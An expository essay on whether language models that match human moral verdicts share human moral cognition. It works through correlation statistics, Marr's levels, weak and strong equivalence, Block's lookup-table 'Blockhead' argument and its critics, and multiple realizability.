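# Why matching human moral verdicts leaves the underlying cognition undetermined

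## Moral verdicts, and what a match between people and language models is said to show

A moral verdict is a judgment that an act is right, wrong or permissible, or a rating of how wrong it is. Psychologists collect verdicts by giving people vignettes, which are short descriptions of cases such as a man stealing a parking space, and asking what they think of the act. They usually want to learn about moral cognition, meaning whatever goes on in a person between reading the case and answering. Since the early 2020s, researchers have given the same vignettes to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and have often got much the same verdicts as they get from people.

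Some researchers infer from this that the models and people share at least some moral cognition. Critics reply that very different processes can produce the same verdicts, so a match does not show which process produced them. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits two or more incompatible explanations. Cognitive scientists faced the same problem before language models existed, whenever they wrote a program that reproduced human answers and had to ask whether it also reproduced human thinking.

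### How researchers measure a match

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple numerical operations. Given a text, it computes how probable each possible next word is (strictly, each token, which may be only part of a word). The software around it picks a word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, compare this to rolling a die with billions of sides, on which more likely words take up more of the sides. Training adjusts the network's billions of parameters until its predictions fit a huge body of human writing. Developers then usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers. No one writes the steps from a case to a verdict into the network by hand.

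To use a model in place of a participant, a researcher writes a prompt containing the vignette, the question, and sometimes a description of the kind of person the model should answer as. The researcher then compares the model's answers with those of people who read the same vignette.

Researchers measure a match differently depending on the form of the answers. When the answers are labels such as "wrong" and "not wrong", they count the cases where the labels agree. By that measure, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, found that three leading models matched the majority of human annotators on 88 to 89 percent of 500 items, although the stated reasons differed. When people disagree with one another, researchers can ask the model the same question many times and compare proportions. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) measures the difference between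 the share of people who call an act acceptable and the share of the model's answers that do, so 70 percent against 95 percent is a gap of 0.25. For ratings on a scale, researchers have usually used the correlation between human and model ratings.

Much of the current discussion started with a correlation reported in 2023 by Dillion, Tandon and colleagues in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* They gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, 16 scenarios as examples, then had it rate 464 others from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral). Those 464 came from five published papers and ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from an oncoming car. The model's ratings correlated with the average human ratings at r = .95, and at above .93 within the age and gender groups the researchers examined. They also ran checks meant to rule out that the model had memorized the scenarios.

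GPT-3.5 did not match people on every scenario. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team but GPT-3.5 did not, and GPT-3.5 judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Dillion and colleagues suggested that moral verdicts may be easy to predict because they depend so heavily on a few features that a model can readily detect, such as an intentional agent, some damage and a vulnerable victim. They called the result "just one anecdote" and the model's inner workings opaque. Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023) quoted Kurt Gray, one of the paper's authors, wondering whether researchers would still need to ask people questions if GPT gave the same answers.

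That question is about prediction, and a good predictor need not work like the thing it predicts. The human side of the comparison is also an average over many raters, so it is not the output of any one person's moral cognition.

### Correlation is not agreement

For ratings h₁ … hₙ from people and m₁ … mₙ from a model, with averages h̄ and m̄, the correlation is

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √[Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²]

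The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, and it equals 1 whenever all the points lie on a rising straight line. If a model's ratings all doubled, or all went up by a point, r would not change. An invented example with five acts and two models shows the consequence.

| Act | People's average | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mocking a stranger | −2 | −4 | −1.5 |
| Jumping a queue | −1 | −2 | −1.5 |
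| Taking a walk | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Holding a door | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Giving blood | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Correlation with people | | 1.00 | .95 |
| Average distance from people | | 1.2 | 0.4 |

Model A has a perfect correlation, but its errors are three times as large as Model B's. Model B gives mocking a stranger and jumping a queue the same score, though people rate the mockery twice as far below neutral. Model B's correlation also depends heavily on the choice of acts. Without the top and bottom rows, its r would be .87. Almost any rater that can tell cruelty from rescue will get a high r on a set of scenarios that runs from one to the other.

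Real models show both faults. In *Scientific Reports*, Matthew Grizzard of Ohio State University and colleagues compared average ratings from 940 people on 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with the predictions of two OpenAI models, one of them the same version of GPT-3.5 that had produced the .95. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that the correlations were again high, but the models' ratings differed clearly and meaningfully from people's on 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did and good or neutral acts as better, which is roughly Model A's error. Like Model B, they also gave many situations the same score. One model used nine distinct scores for all 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values.

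Language models often exaggerate patterns in human moral judgment. Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, used dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group or another. GPT-4 models mostly favored the same choices as people, but on a measure of how much a feature affects the choice, their preferences for saving humans over animals and larger groups over smaller ones were above 0.9, compared with 0.6 for people. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight vignette studies with four models and found that the models also tended to exaggerate human effects, partly because their answers varied less than people's.

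Newer models have narrowed the gap. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, collected ratings from 727 Americans on 144 scenarios, half of them newly written, and found correlations from .93 for GPT-3.5 to .97 for GPT-5. Although GPT-5 had the highest correlation, its ratings were further from people's than those of Qwen-3-32B, a smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with an average squared error of 1.00 compared with 0.57. Of the four models tested, only GPT-3.5 showed a reliable tendency to rate scenarios more harshly or more kindly than people did.

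In the same study, the researchers split their human raters into random halves, and the two halves' averages differed by 0.23 points per scenario. A model that differs from the human average by that much matches it about as well as another sample of people would. So a statistically reliable gap can still be trivial, and its size matters more than the number of scenarios in which a test detects one.

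Better statistics still compare verdicts with verdicts, and few evaluations do anything else. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar in the proceedings of a 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, covers 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test the moral competence of language models. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 scored them against some reference standard, such as the answers of crowd workers or experts. Only 33 asked the model to state a reason for its verdict, and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. None investigated whether the stated reason produced the verdict. Such evaluations can establish that models and people answer alike, but they provide very little evidence about how either arrives at the answer.

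### Function, procedure and mechanism

Suppose the remaining gaps closed and a model's verdicts became indistinguishable from people's. A distinction from David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, helps to state what would still be open. In his 1982 book *Vision*, he argued that a full account of an information-processing system has to cover three levels. The computational level is what the system computes and why that is the appropriate thing to compute. The algorithmic level is how the system computes it, with what representations and steps. The implementation level is the physical parts that carry out those steps.

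Three terms apply Marr's levels to moral judgment. A system's *verdict function* f assigns a verdict f(c) to every case c, whatever process produces the verdict. Marr's computational level covers both what a system computes and why, but the verdict function covers only what it computes. A *procedure* is the sequence of steps and representations by which the system gets from a case to a verdict. A *mechanism* consists of the parts that carry out the procedure, such as neurons in a person or layers of numerical units in a language model, and the way those parts interact.

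Two different methods can produce the same answer, as multiplying 23 by 14 shows. The school method multiplies 23 by 4 to get 92, multiplies 23 by 10 to get 230, and adds the two to get 322. A much older method needs no multiplication tables. It uses two columns. The left column starts with 23 and halves each number, dropping remainders, to get 23, 11, 5, 2, 1. The right column starts with 14 and doubles each number to get 14, 28, 56, 112, 224. The method then crosses out each row whose left-hand number is even (here the row with 2 and 112) and adds the remaining right-hand numbers, which gives 14 + 28 + 56 + 224 = 322.

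The two methods agree on every pair of positive whole numbers, so they compute the same function by different procedures. Nobody can tell from the answer "322" alone which method someone used. Either method can also be carried out on paper, on an abacus or in a chip, so two systems can share a procedure without sharing a mechanism.

In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems *weakly equivalent* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and *strongly equivalent* if they also use the same procedure. A pupil using the school method and a pupil using the halving method are only weakly equivalent.

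Whether two procedures are strongly equivalent depends on what counts as a step. Described loosely, both methods split one number into parts, multiply the other number by each part and add the results, so on that description they are the same procedure. Pylyshyn proposed specifying the basic operations available to a system, which he called its functional architecture, and comparing procedures at that level of detail. Psychologists have no agreed list of basic operations for moral judgment, in people or in language models. A claim that the two "reason alike" can therefore be true at a coarse level of detail and false at a finer one, so anyone making the claim needs to specify the level.

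By these definitions, the published matches are modest. Even weak equivalence requires identical outputs in every possible case, while a study usually tests a few hundred cases and reports a close fit to the average human verdict.

### The disputed inference

Almeida and colleagues present the reasoning behind the inference as one of two hypotheses that their experiments test. They assume that chips and brains differ, but leave open whether people and models share an abstract logic relating inputs to outputs. If the two do share one, their answers should match closely, and researchers could use what they know about human psychology to understand the models.

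One of their examples shows how much hangs on that last move. People tend to rate an act as more of a cause of some outcome when the act was morally abnormal. A leading explanation is that people judge causes by imagining how things might have gone otherwise, and that moral abnormality affects which alternatives they imagine. Suppose a model's causal ratings show the same pattern. Carrying the explanation over to the model then means crediting it with something like that consideration of alternatives, which is a claim about procedure, on evidence about outputs. Almeida and colleagues stay neutral on whether models have mental states at all, and the systematic differences they found made them cautious about treating models as substitutes for people. The inference itself can be written out like this:

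1. On the vignettes tested so far, a language model's verdicts closely match people's.
2. The match would hold on other vignettes too, so the model and people have roughly the same verdict function.
3. Systems with roughly the same verdict function reach their verdicts by roughly the same procedure.
4. The procedure by which people reach their verdicts is moral cognition.
5. Therefore the model has moral cognition of the same kind as people's.

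The step from premise 1 to premise 2 generalizes from a sample, and it can fail as any such generalization can. Studies that reword the vignettes challenge this step. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a model's agreement with people on a set of basic cases is partly independent of whether its verdicts shift as people's do when the context changes. Premise 4 is a simplification, since people may well use several procedures, but this makes little difference to the argument here.

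Premise 3, that the same verdicts imply the same process, is the disputed step. In Pylyshyn's terms, it moves from weak equivalence to strong equivalence. The two ways of multiplying show that this inference does not always hold, so a defender needs a weaker claim, such as that a shared procedure is the *probable* explanation of a match. How strongly a match supports a shared procedure depends on the probability of a match if the procedures are the same, divided by its probability if they differ. If the two probabilities are equal, the match is no evidence either way. There is reason to think the second probability is high for language models, because developers train them to predict what people write, and people write down many moral verdicts. A network that predicted this text in a quite inhuman way would be likely to reproduce the verdicts too.

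There are three views on premise 3. The first is that behavior never determines the process behind it, so the premise fails however many verdicts agree. The best-known support for this view is the philosopher Ned Block's imagined machine that looks up every answer in a table. The second is that moral judgment requires only the right behavior, so a system that reliably gives the right verdicts is judging morally whatever its procedure, and premise 3 is unnecessary. The third is that sufficiently varied behavior does reveal process, so a restricted form of premise 3 becomes credible once the comparison covers enough different cases, questions and measures to rule out the rival procedures.

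## The argument from a machine that looks up every answer

The best-known argument that behavior never determines process began as an attack on a definition of intelligence. In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed what is now called the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Some people then defined intelligence as passing this test. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued that no definition of this kind can work, and he began by improving the definition as much as he could.

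### The definition under attack

Human judges are a poor measure of intelligence. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. A remark about a frightened father, for example, would trigger a stock question about fathers. The program was convincing enough that his secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it. A judge could also reject an intelligent machine because its style was odd. Block therefore left the judge out. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply without already relying on the notion of intelligence, though he doubted that this was possible.

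Block also replaced the *disposition* to reply sensibly with the *capacity* to do so, because a paralyzed person, or a clever one who has decided to play dumb, has the capacity but not the disposition. On the improved definition, intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks, "whatever they may be". Block used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, rather than being brighter than someone else.

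The words "whatever they may be" extend the definition to counterfactual behavior, meaning what a system would have answered had the remarks been different. This matters because a single good transcript might be luck. The definition also escapes the usual objections to behaviorism, the view that having a mind is a matter of how one behaves or would behave. A good enough actor could fake pain without feeling any, but it is much harder to see how anything could fake intelligence in every conversation it might have without being intelligent.

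### The string-searching machine

Block described a machine that could hold a conversation by looking up every reply. Its builders start with every series of sentences that a typist could type in an hour. The set is unimaginably large but finite, because nobody can type more than a limited number of letters in that time. A team of programmers with a great deal of time and money goes through the set and keeps each series that reads as a conversation in which the second speaker replies sensibly. The first speaker can say silly things, and nonsense counts as a sensible reply if he asks for it. To make the replies convincing, the programmers would probably have to imitate a particular person, and Block suggested his Aunt Bertha.

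The machine holds the finished list on tape and works like this:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds every conversation on the list that begins with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds every conversation that begins with A, B and C, picks one at random and types its fourth sentence.

The machine continues this way until the hour is up. Suppose the judge mentions a brother called Tom at the start and asks for the brother's name half an hour later. The machine types "Tom", although it has made no note of the brother's name. Every stored conversation that still matches the exchange so far begins with the remark about Tom, and the programmers had seen that remark when they approved the later reply.

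Block also described a version that searches a tree. The programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each remark the judge could make next, and so on, with each exchange branching from the one before. If the judge had three possible remarks at each turn and the conversation lasted three exchanges, the tree would need 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 replies. Writing out the same 27 conversations separately would take 81 replies, because the openings they share would be repeated. With k possible remarks and n exchanges, the tree holds k + k² + … + kⁿ replies.

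In any one conversation the judge follows a single path through the tree. The unused branches give the machine its counterfactual behavior, because they contain a sensible reply to anything else the judge might have typed. The machine's success therefore doesn't depend on the judge asking the expected questions.

Block admitted that replying sensibly falls short of replying as a particular person would. But the programmers could use a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out her reply to each remark, then store those replies and even her hesitations. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that she would probably take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and that a table can store a delay with each character.

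Block thought the argument applied to more than typing. An intelligent creature could have eyes that send its brain pictures made of black and white dots. Only finitely many such pictures are possible, so only finitely many series of them can occur in a given time, and programmers could in principle list a response to each. A robot with that list would act in every situation as a person would. Philosophers now call the machine Blockhead. Pautz and Stoljar credit the name to Frank Jackson in their *Introduction* to a 2019 book on Block's philosophy.

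In Block's opinion, the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". The cleverness in its replies belongs to the programmers, and the machine only finds the right place on the tape.

### A table of moral verdicts

A moral version can be much smaller. It could cover a set of vignettes that each combine an act, a victim, a state of mind and a result. With 10 acts, 6 kinds of victim, 3 states of mind (on purpose, carelessly, by accident) and 4 results, there are 10 × 6 × 3 × 4 = 720 vignettes. Researchers could ask 100 people to rate each one in whole numbers from −4 to 4 and enter the averages in a file. A short program would then take in a vignette, find its line in the file and print the average. Together, the file and program form a *lookup table*, which stores an answer for every possible input and computes nothing beyond finding the entry.

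The program's ratings have a correlation of exactly 1 with the human averages, and the average distance between them is zero. Its ratings also change as people's do when a vignette is edited, so replacing "on purpose" with "by accident" moves both by the same amount. Nothing in the program represents intention, and it would work the same way if someone replaced the text of every vignette with a serial number. But a psychologist who saw only the ratings might report that the program is sensitive to intention.

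This program has nothing to return for the 721st vignette, so a critic could expose it by asking about one. A bigger table, in the spirit of Block, would fix this. A vocabulary of 10,000 words yields a little over 10⁸⁰⁰ strings of up to 200 words, which include every vignette of that length, however it is reworded. Nobody could fill in a table with people's verdicts on all these vignettes, but its verdict function would match people's on every one.

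People and the table would then be weakly equivalent over those vignettes without being strongly equivalent. This refutes the claim that systems with the same verdict function *must* reach their verdicts by the same procedure. Block needs his readers to accept that a lookup machine has no intelligence, but here the table only has to use a different procedure from people. Finding a line in a file is different from anything psychologists have proposed for human moral judgment. Even someone who insists that the table judges right and wrong would have to grant that it does so differently from people.

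### What follows and what does not

Block concluded that no behavioral capacity is sufficient for intelligence. He defended a doctrine he called *psychologism*, which holds that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the character of the information processing behind it. On this view, two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet one could be fully intelligent while the other had no intelligence at all.

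Block's argument does not imply that intelligence requires processing like ours, and he used another imaginary case to make this clear. People meet Martians whose behavior is indistinguishable from their own. The two species trade, write for each other's journals and enjoy each other's movies. Then their psychologists discover that the underlying processes are very different. Block compared the difference to a choice facing an engineer who is designing a machine to draw inferences from English sentences. The engineer could write rules that operate on English directly, or have the machine first translate the sentences into an artificial language, which would make the rules simpler but add the work of translating. Humans and Martians differ as if their designers had made a whole series of such choices differently. Block wrote that it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians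 are not intelligent.

Block's two examples are consistent because, in defending psychologism, he claimed only that at least one kind of processing cannot amount to intelligence, however good the replies. He did not claim that all intelligent behavior comes from one kind of processing. The account of intelligence he favored, as Pautz and Stoljar describe it, requires the right computations but allows very different hardware to carry them out (multiple realizability).

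Block said that lookup lacks a "richness" of information processing, perhaps to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving, and said he wished he could be more specific. He thought a counterexample could succeed without a more specific account, just as anyone could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive without having a better definition. The vagueness matters more when the question is about a real system. A language model is plainly not a bare list of sentences, but "richness" gives no way to tell whether it has enough of what the list lacks.

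The Martian example also shows that the earlier argument from matching verdicts to moral cognition "of the same kind as people's" conflates whether a language model makes moral judgments with whether it makes them the way people do. A model could reach its verdicts in a way completely unlike people's and still be making moral judgments, as a Martian presumably would. But its moral cognition would then be of a different kind, and psychologists could not assume that what they had learned about people's procedure held for the model.

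### Whose intelligence is it?

An obvious objection is that Block's reasoning would credit any machine's intelligence to its programmers, since programmers design every intelligent machine. Block replied that his argument doesn't rely on that principle. If engineers ever build an intelligent machine, they will presumably give it ways to learn and solve problems, and what it then works out will be its own achievement, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child even though the parents helped produce it. The string-searcher is different because somebody already thought of each of its replies, so if it makes a good pun, the programmers can identify which of them came up with it.

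Another objection is that people ordinarily call something intelligent because of what it can do, and Block has merely changed the word's meaning by adding a condition about the thing's insides. Block answered with a story about chess. Jones plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once. He moves second against one and first against the other, so he copies the first grandmaster's move onto the second board, copies the second grandmaster's reply back onto the first, and so on. Anyone who learns how he does it stops taking the games as evidence that he is a genius. Block argued that the ordinary concept of intelligence therefore already allows for misleading performances.

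Jones is a fair model of the table of 720 ratings, which relays the verdicts of the people who filled it in. But McDermott raises a difficulty for Block. Everyone agrees that a two-way radio with a person at the other end is not a counterexample, because the person is doing the talking. Block thought his machine was different because the programmers never hear the judge's questions. McDermott imagines actors who record replies to every possible remark one turn before the judge makes it, then two turns before, then three, until they have recorded the entire tree in advance. If the judge is talking to the actors at the start of this series, McDermott sees no point at which that stops being true. On this view, the judge is still talking to intelligent people through the machine, with a delay.

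Block addressed this in a footnote. If the same tape had come into existence by a cosmic accident, nobody would have written the replies the machine relays. Its processing would be as elementary as before, though, and Block held that it would be no more intelligent. So his argument rests on the simplicity of the processing, and the programmers mainly make the story easier to follow.

McDermott directs his main argument at that simplicity. He asks readers to grant that a program could model Aunt Bertha's mind and be as intelligent as she is. Compilers, which prepare programs to run, sometimes speed them up by "unrolling" a loop, which means replacing an instruction to repeat a step with several written-out copies of that step. McDermott argues that, because the test lasts only an hour, a long series of such rewrites could turn the whole model into a lookup table without changing any answers.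 He finds no plausible step at which the intelligence would vanish, so he infers that the table might be intelligent too.

That does make the comparison with a toaster look hasty. But small changes can add up to a large one even if no single step is decisive, as when someone goes bald. McDermott's argument supports Block on the narrower question of procedure, because it starts with one program and ends with another that gives all the same answers by entirely different steps.

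### Size, length and search

Block's machine would have to store more strings than there are particles in the universe. The psychologist George Miller and colleagues had estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block supposed, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of these make sense and that an hour's test uses 100 of them, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

Block replied that his argument requires only that the machine be *logically* possible, meaning that its description contains no contradiction. The definition he was attacking is a claim about what intelligence is, so one possible case of the capacity without the intelligence refutes it, whether or not anyone could build the machine. He considered the suggestion that the definition was a law of psychology, which an impossible machine could not refute. But the machine, if it is impossible, is impossible because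 of physics. A universe in which matter could store unlimited information might contain the machine alongside people whose psychology was exactly like ours, and the supposed law would be false there. He also tried to shrink the machine, for example by restricting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English or by adding a few of Weizenbaum's tricks, but he conceded that such measures only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

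The machine also depends on the test having a fixed length, such as an hour, that the programmers know in advance. Block pointed out that people could not pass an endless test either, because they die. His imagined critic replies that human language ability has no built-in limit, and that only boredom, forgetting and death get in the way. Block accepted that people may have an unlimited capacity in this idealized sense and that his machine does not. But to describe the idealization, the critic has to separate the mechanisms that process language from memory, motivation and emotion, and say what would happen if the language mechanisms had unlimited help from the others. That requires a theory of internal processes, which a behavioral definition was supposed to avoid.

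Block gave a similar reply to an amendment he credited to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Artificial intelligence researchers had long said that the point of intelligence is to avoid searches that grow exponentially, where each further step in a task multiplies the work. So the definition could require a system to produce sensible replies without such a search. Block answered that this concedes his point, since it makes intelligence depend partly on how a system produces its replies. He also thought the amendment was ambiguous. If it means delaying exponential growth for long enough, some version of his machine might qualify. If it means avoiding that growth altogether, people might fail, because human thinking may only delay it too.

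In any case, Block doubted that the amendment would exclude every unintelligent device. A computer could imitate a person by calculating the path of every particle in that person's body. This would mean solving the same equations repeatedly, with no exponential search, but Block was inclined to say that the computer would be calculating particle paths and not thinking the person's thoughts. He admitted that he had only sketched the argument, and readers who think a detailed enough simulation of a mind is a mind will not accept it.

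*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) makes a proposal similar to Dennett's amendment. It gives a table with m entries of b bits each a score of log₂m / (mb), which falls toward zero as the table grows. The 720 moral ratings need about 10 bits each, so a table of them scores log₂720 / 7,200, or roughly 0.001, even though it matches people perfectly. The measure separates lookup from more compact methods, but it does so by counting what a system stores, so by Block's standard it is also a concession that behavior is not enough.

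### Ben-Yami's objection

In *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005) agrees with Block that the machine has no intelligence, but he argues that the fault lies in its linguistic behavior and that its internal processes are irrelevant. He holds that the example even supports a form of behaviorism, and he cites Wittgenstein for the view that, where psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

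Ben-Yami's objection works only if the machine behaves differently from a person somewhere. The typing version does, since it can produce the sentence "I'd better take an umbrella" but never takes one. The table of 720 ratings can do even less. It cannot explain a verdict, apologize, or refuse to go along with something it has rated −4. The objection is strong against small tables like this, and it is a useful warning about how little of moral life a set of ratings covers.

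This objection is weaker against the robot. Whenever a critic names a missing behavior, Block can add it to the table, until the robot does everything a person would do in every situation. A behaviorist then has to call the robot intelligent or show that it is logically impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* gives these as the two ways to resist Block. One could instead count how a speaker learned its words as part of its linguistic behavior. But that is a fact about the speaker's past, and two systems that learned their words differently could have exactly the same capacities now.

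Even if Ben-Yami is right about intelligence, his position supports the view that the right behavior is all that matters, not the inference from matching verdicts to matching procedures. If there may be chaos inside a creature that talks and acts as people do, its talk and actions do not reveal what is inside.

### From a possible rival to a live one

Block's machine refutes a definition, but because it is merely possible, it does not refute the weaker claim that a shared procedure is the *probable* explanation of a match. Copeland and Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, defend Turing with a similar point. They read him as holding that a machine that does well in the test does in fact think, which is a claim about the actual world rather than every possible one.

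A match in verdicts only multiplies such a rival's prior odds by the ratio of probabilities described earlier. A complete table of human verdicts makes a match certain. Suppose a shared procedure makes it only 50 percent likely, because people and models might still differ in what they have learned. The match then doubles the odds in favor of the table. But if those odds were one to a trillion beforehand, they are now one to 500 billion, which is still too low to worry about.

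Further matching verdicts can never count against the hypothesis that a system uses a complete lookup table, since that hypothesis predicts all of them. Verdicts alone therefore cannot exclude every rival explanation, and in this sense the view that behavior never determines process is correct. But scientists also know roughly how much a system can store and how it came to be the way it is, and that knowledge makes a complete table very improbable.

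Block reasoned like this about people. When his imagined critic asked how he could be sure that humans are not string-searchers, he called the idea patent nonsense and said that the experiments in any journal of cognitive psychology were overwhelming evidence against it. He rightly saw no conflict with his main argument. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) defends behavioral tests on the same basis. A researcher can use them as evidence of inner processes without claiming that intelligence consists in passing them. However, Block's robot would pass some of these tests, including one of whether it can track another person's false beliefs.

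The idea deserves more serious consideration for language models, since training could in principle have produced something like a lookup table. *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats this as a real hypothesis about how the models work. It concludes that behavioral tests do not strictly prove that a model uses internal representations, but make the lookup explanation highly implausible in the cases it discusses.

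A partial lookup table, unlike a complete one, could fit inside a real model. The ratings for the 464 published scenarios that Dillion and colleagues used would fit on a few sheets of paper. A model could have memorized some of them in training, so the researchers checked for memorization. Testing a model on new vignettes can rule out this explanation. Any alternative that remains plausible after such a test has to compute verdicts for unfamiliar cases, fit inside a real network and be something that training could plausibly produce. Block's machine fails the last two conditions, so a critic who wants to cast doubt on an actual model has to find a different procedure that meets all three and still gives people's verdicts.

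## The argument from many procedures that give the same verdicts

Rivals that meet those three conditions are easy to find, because ordinary ways of reaching a verdict can agree on every case in a study. A critic can point to these instead of Block's impossible machine, and so does not have to overcome that machine's tiny prior odds.

### Three procedures for eight vignettes

Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill someone, and a bystander can prevent this only by doing something that kills another person. Psychologists call such cases sacrificial dilemmas. They can differ in three features, each either present or absent. The harm is a means if the bystander pushes a person in front of the trolley so that the body stops it, and a side effect if the bystander steers the trolley onto another track where the person happens to be standing. The person killed may or may not have consented to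 die. The trolley may threaten five people or only one, so the act may or may not save more people than it kills.

This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 vignettes. Suppose people call the act wrong in exactly two of them, those in which the harm is a means and the person has not consented. (Real verdicts are messier.) A rule could reproduce this pattern by first checking whether the harm is a means and, if it is, checking for consent and calling the act wrong if there is none. A weighted sum could also reproduce it by adding 2 points if the harm is a means, subtracting 2 if the person consented, and calling the act wrong if the total is above 1. Memorizing the eight vignettes and their verdicts would work too.

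| Harm is a means | Consent | More saved than lost | Rule | Weighted sum | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Wrong | 2, wrong | Wrong |
| Yes | No | No | Wrong | 2, wrong | Wrong |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Permissible | 0, permissible | Permissible |
| Yes | Yes | No | Permissible | 0, permissible | Permissible |
| No | No | Yes | Permissible | 0, permissible | Permissible |
| No | No | No | Permissible | 0, permissible | Permissible |
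| No | Yes | Yes | Permissible | −2, permissible | Permissible |
| No | Yes | No | Permissible | −2, permissible | Permissible |

Eight vignettes with two possible verdicts each allow 2⁸ = 256 patterns. A perfect match eliminates 255 of them, along with every procedure that would have produced them, but infinitely many procedures remain. If a is the weight on means, b the weight on consent and t the threshold, the sum gives the right eight verdicts whenever a > t ≥ 0 and a − b ≤ t, so weights of 3 and 5 with a threshold of 2 also work. A system that stops applying the rule once a thousand lives are at stake would match too, since no vignette involves more than five lives.

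The procedures can give different verdicts when the features come in degrees. Suppose the person agreed only under heavy pressure, which counts as 0.4 of full consent, and a barrier helped the body stop the trolley, so the harm counts as 0.8 of a means. The weighted sum is 2 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, which is below 1, so the verdict is "permissible". The rule needs yes-or-no inputs. If it rounds each number to 0 or 1, it treats the case as harm used as a means without consent, and the verdict is "wrong".

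The memory has no entry for this case. If it uses the most similar stored vignette instead, it also gives "wrong", and it agrees with the rule for any values of the two degrees (apart from exact ties), because finding the nearest stored case is equivalent to rounding. So the new vignette distinguishes the sum from the other two procedures, but not those two from each other. Grading consent alone would not have distinguished any of the three, because with means at its full value, the sum switches to "permissible" when consent reaches 0.5, which is also where the rounding switches.

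Procedures can also rely on different features that happen to occur together in the test cases. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers might fit both the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and the rule that slitted pupils do, until someone shows it a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils. Budding also describes a real image model that recognized horses by a watermark. Every horse picture in its training and test sets carried the watermark, so its high accuracy did not reveal the problem. Similarly, if every wrongful act in a set of moral vignettes leaves a victim in pain, a system that detects pain will give the same verdicts as one that detects wrongful intentions.

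### Different hardware and different procedures

Critics often support this argument with *multiple realizability*, the idea that different underlying structures can implement the same kind of mental state or function. The philosopher Hilary Putnam developed the idea in the 1960s to argue against the theory that each type of mental state is a type of physical state, so that pain, for example, is a certain kind of neural activity. Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States are Not*, summarized his evidence. The brain can reassign its functions, as when a right-handed person processes language in the right hemisphere after an early injury. Evolution often produces similar results from different materials, so a species only distantly related to humans might feel pain despite having a quite different physiology. And if machines can have mental states at all, engineers could probably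 build one that resembled an organism psychologically but not physically.

In *Special Sciences* (1974), Jerry Fodor compared psychology with economics. People can pay with strings of shells, banknotes or signed checks. An economic law about payments covers them all, although they have nothing interesting in common physically. Fodor thought psychological laws could likewise cover different kinds of brain, or things without brains.

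On one version of this view, the different structures share a *machine table*, which lists what a system does and which state it enters next for each combination of state and input. Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, gives the example of a Coke machine that has two states and charges ten cents for a Coke. In the first state, a dime produces a Coke, while a nickel only moves the machine into the second state. In the second state, a nickel produces a Coke, a dime produces a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to the first state. Anything that goes through these steps realizes the table, whether it is a device made of gears or chips or a clerk who remembers if a nickel has already been paid.

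Those devices use different mechanisms to carry out the same procedure. The two ways of multiplying 23 by 14 are different procedures that compute the same function.

Only a difference in procedure threatens the inference from matching verdicts to shared moral cognition. If a language model went through the same steps as a person, the fact that it runs on chips would be no objection. Multiple realizability, the possibility of carrying out the same procedure on different hardware, even helps those who make the inference, because without it no computer could share any cognition with people. Critics must instead rely on the fact that many procedures can give the same verdict in every case. Block and Fodor made a similar point: even if an idealized computer might reproduce all of an organism's inputs and outputs, it would not follow that the organism had a single best description of the states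 in between.

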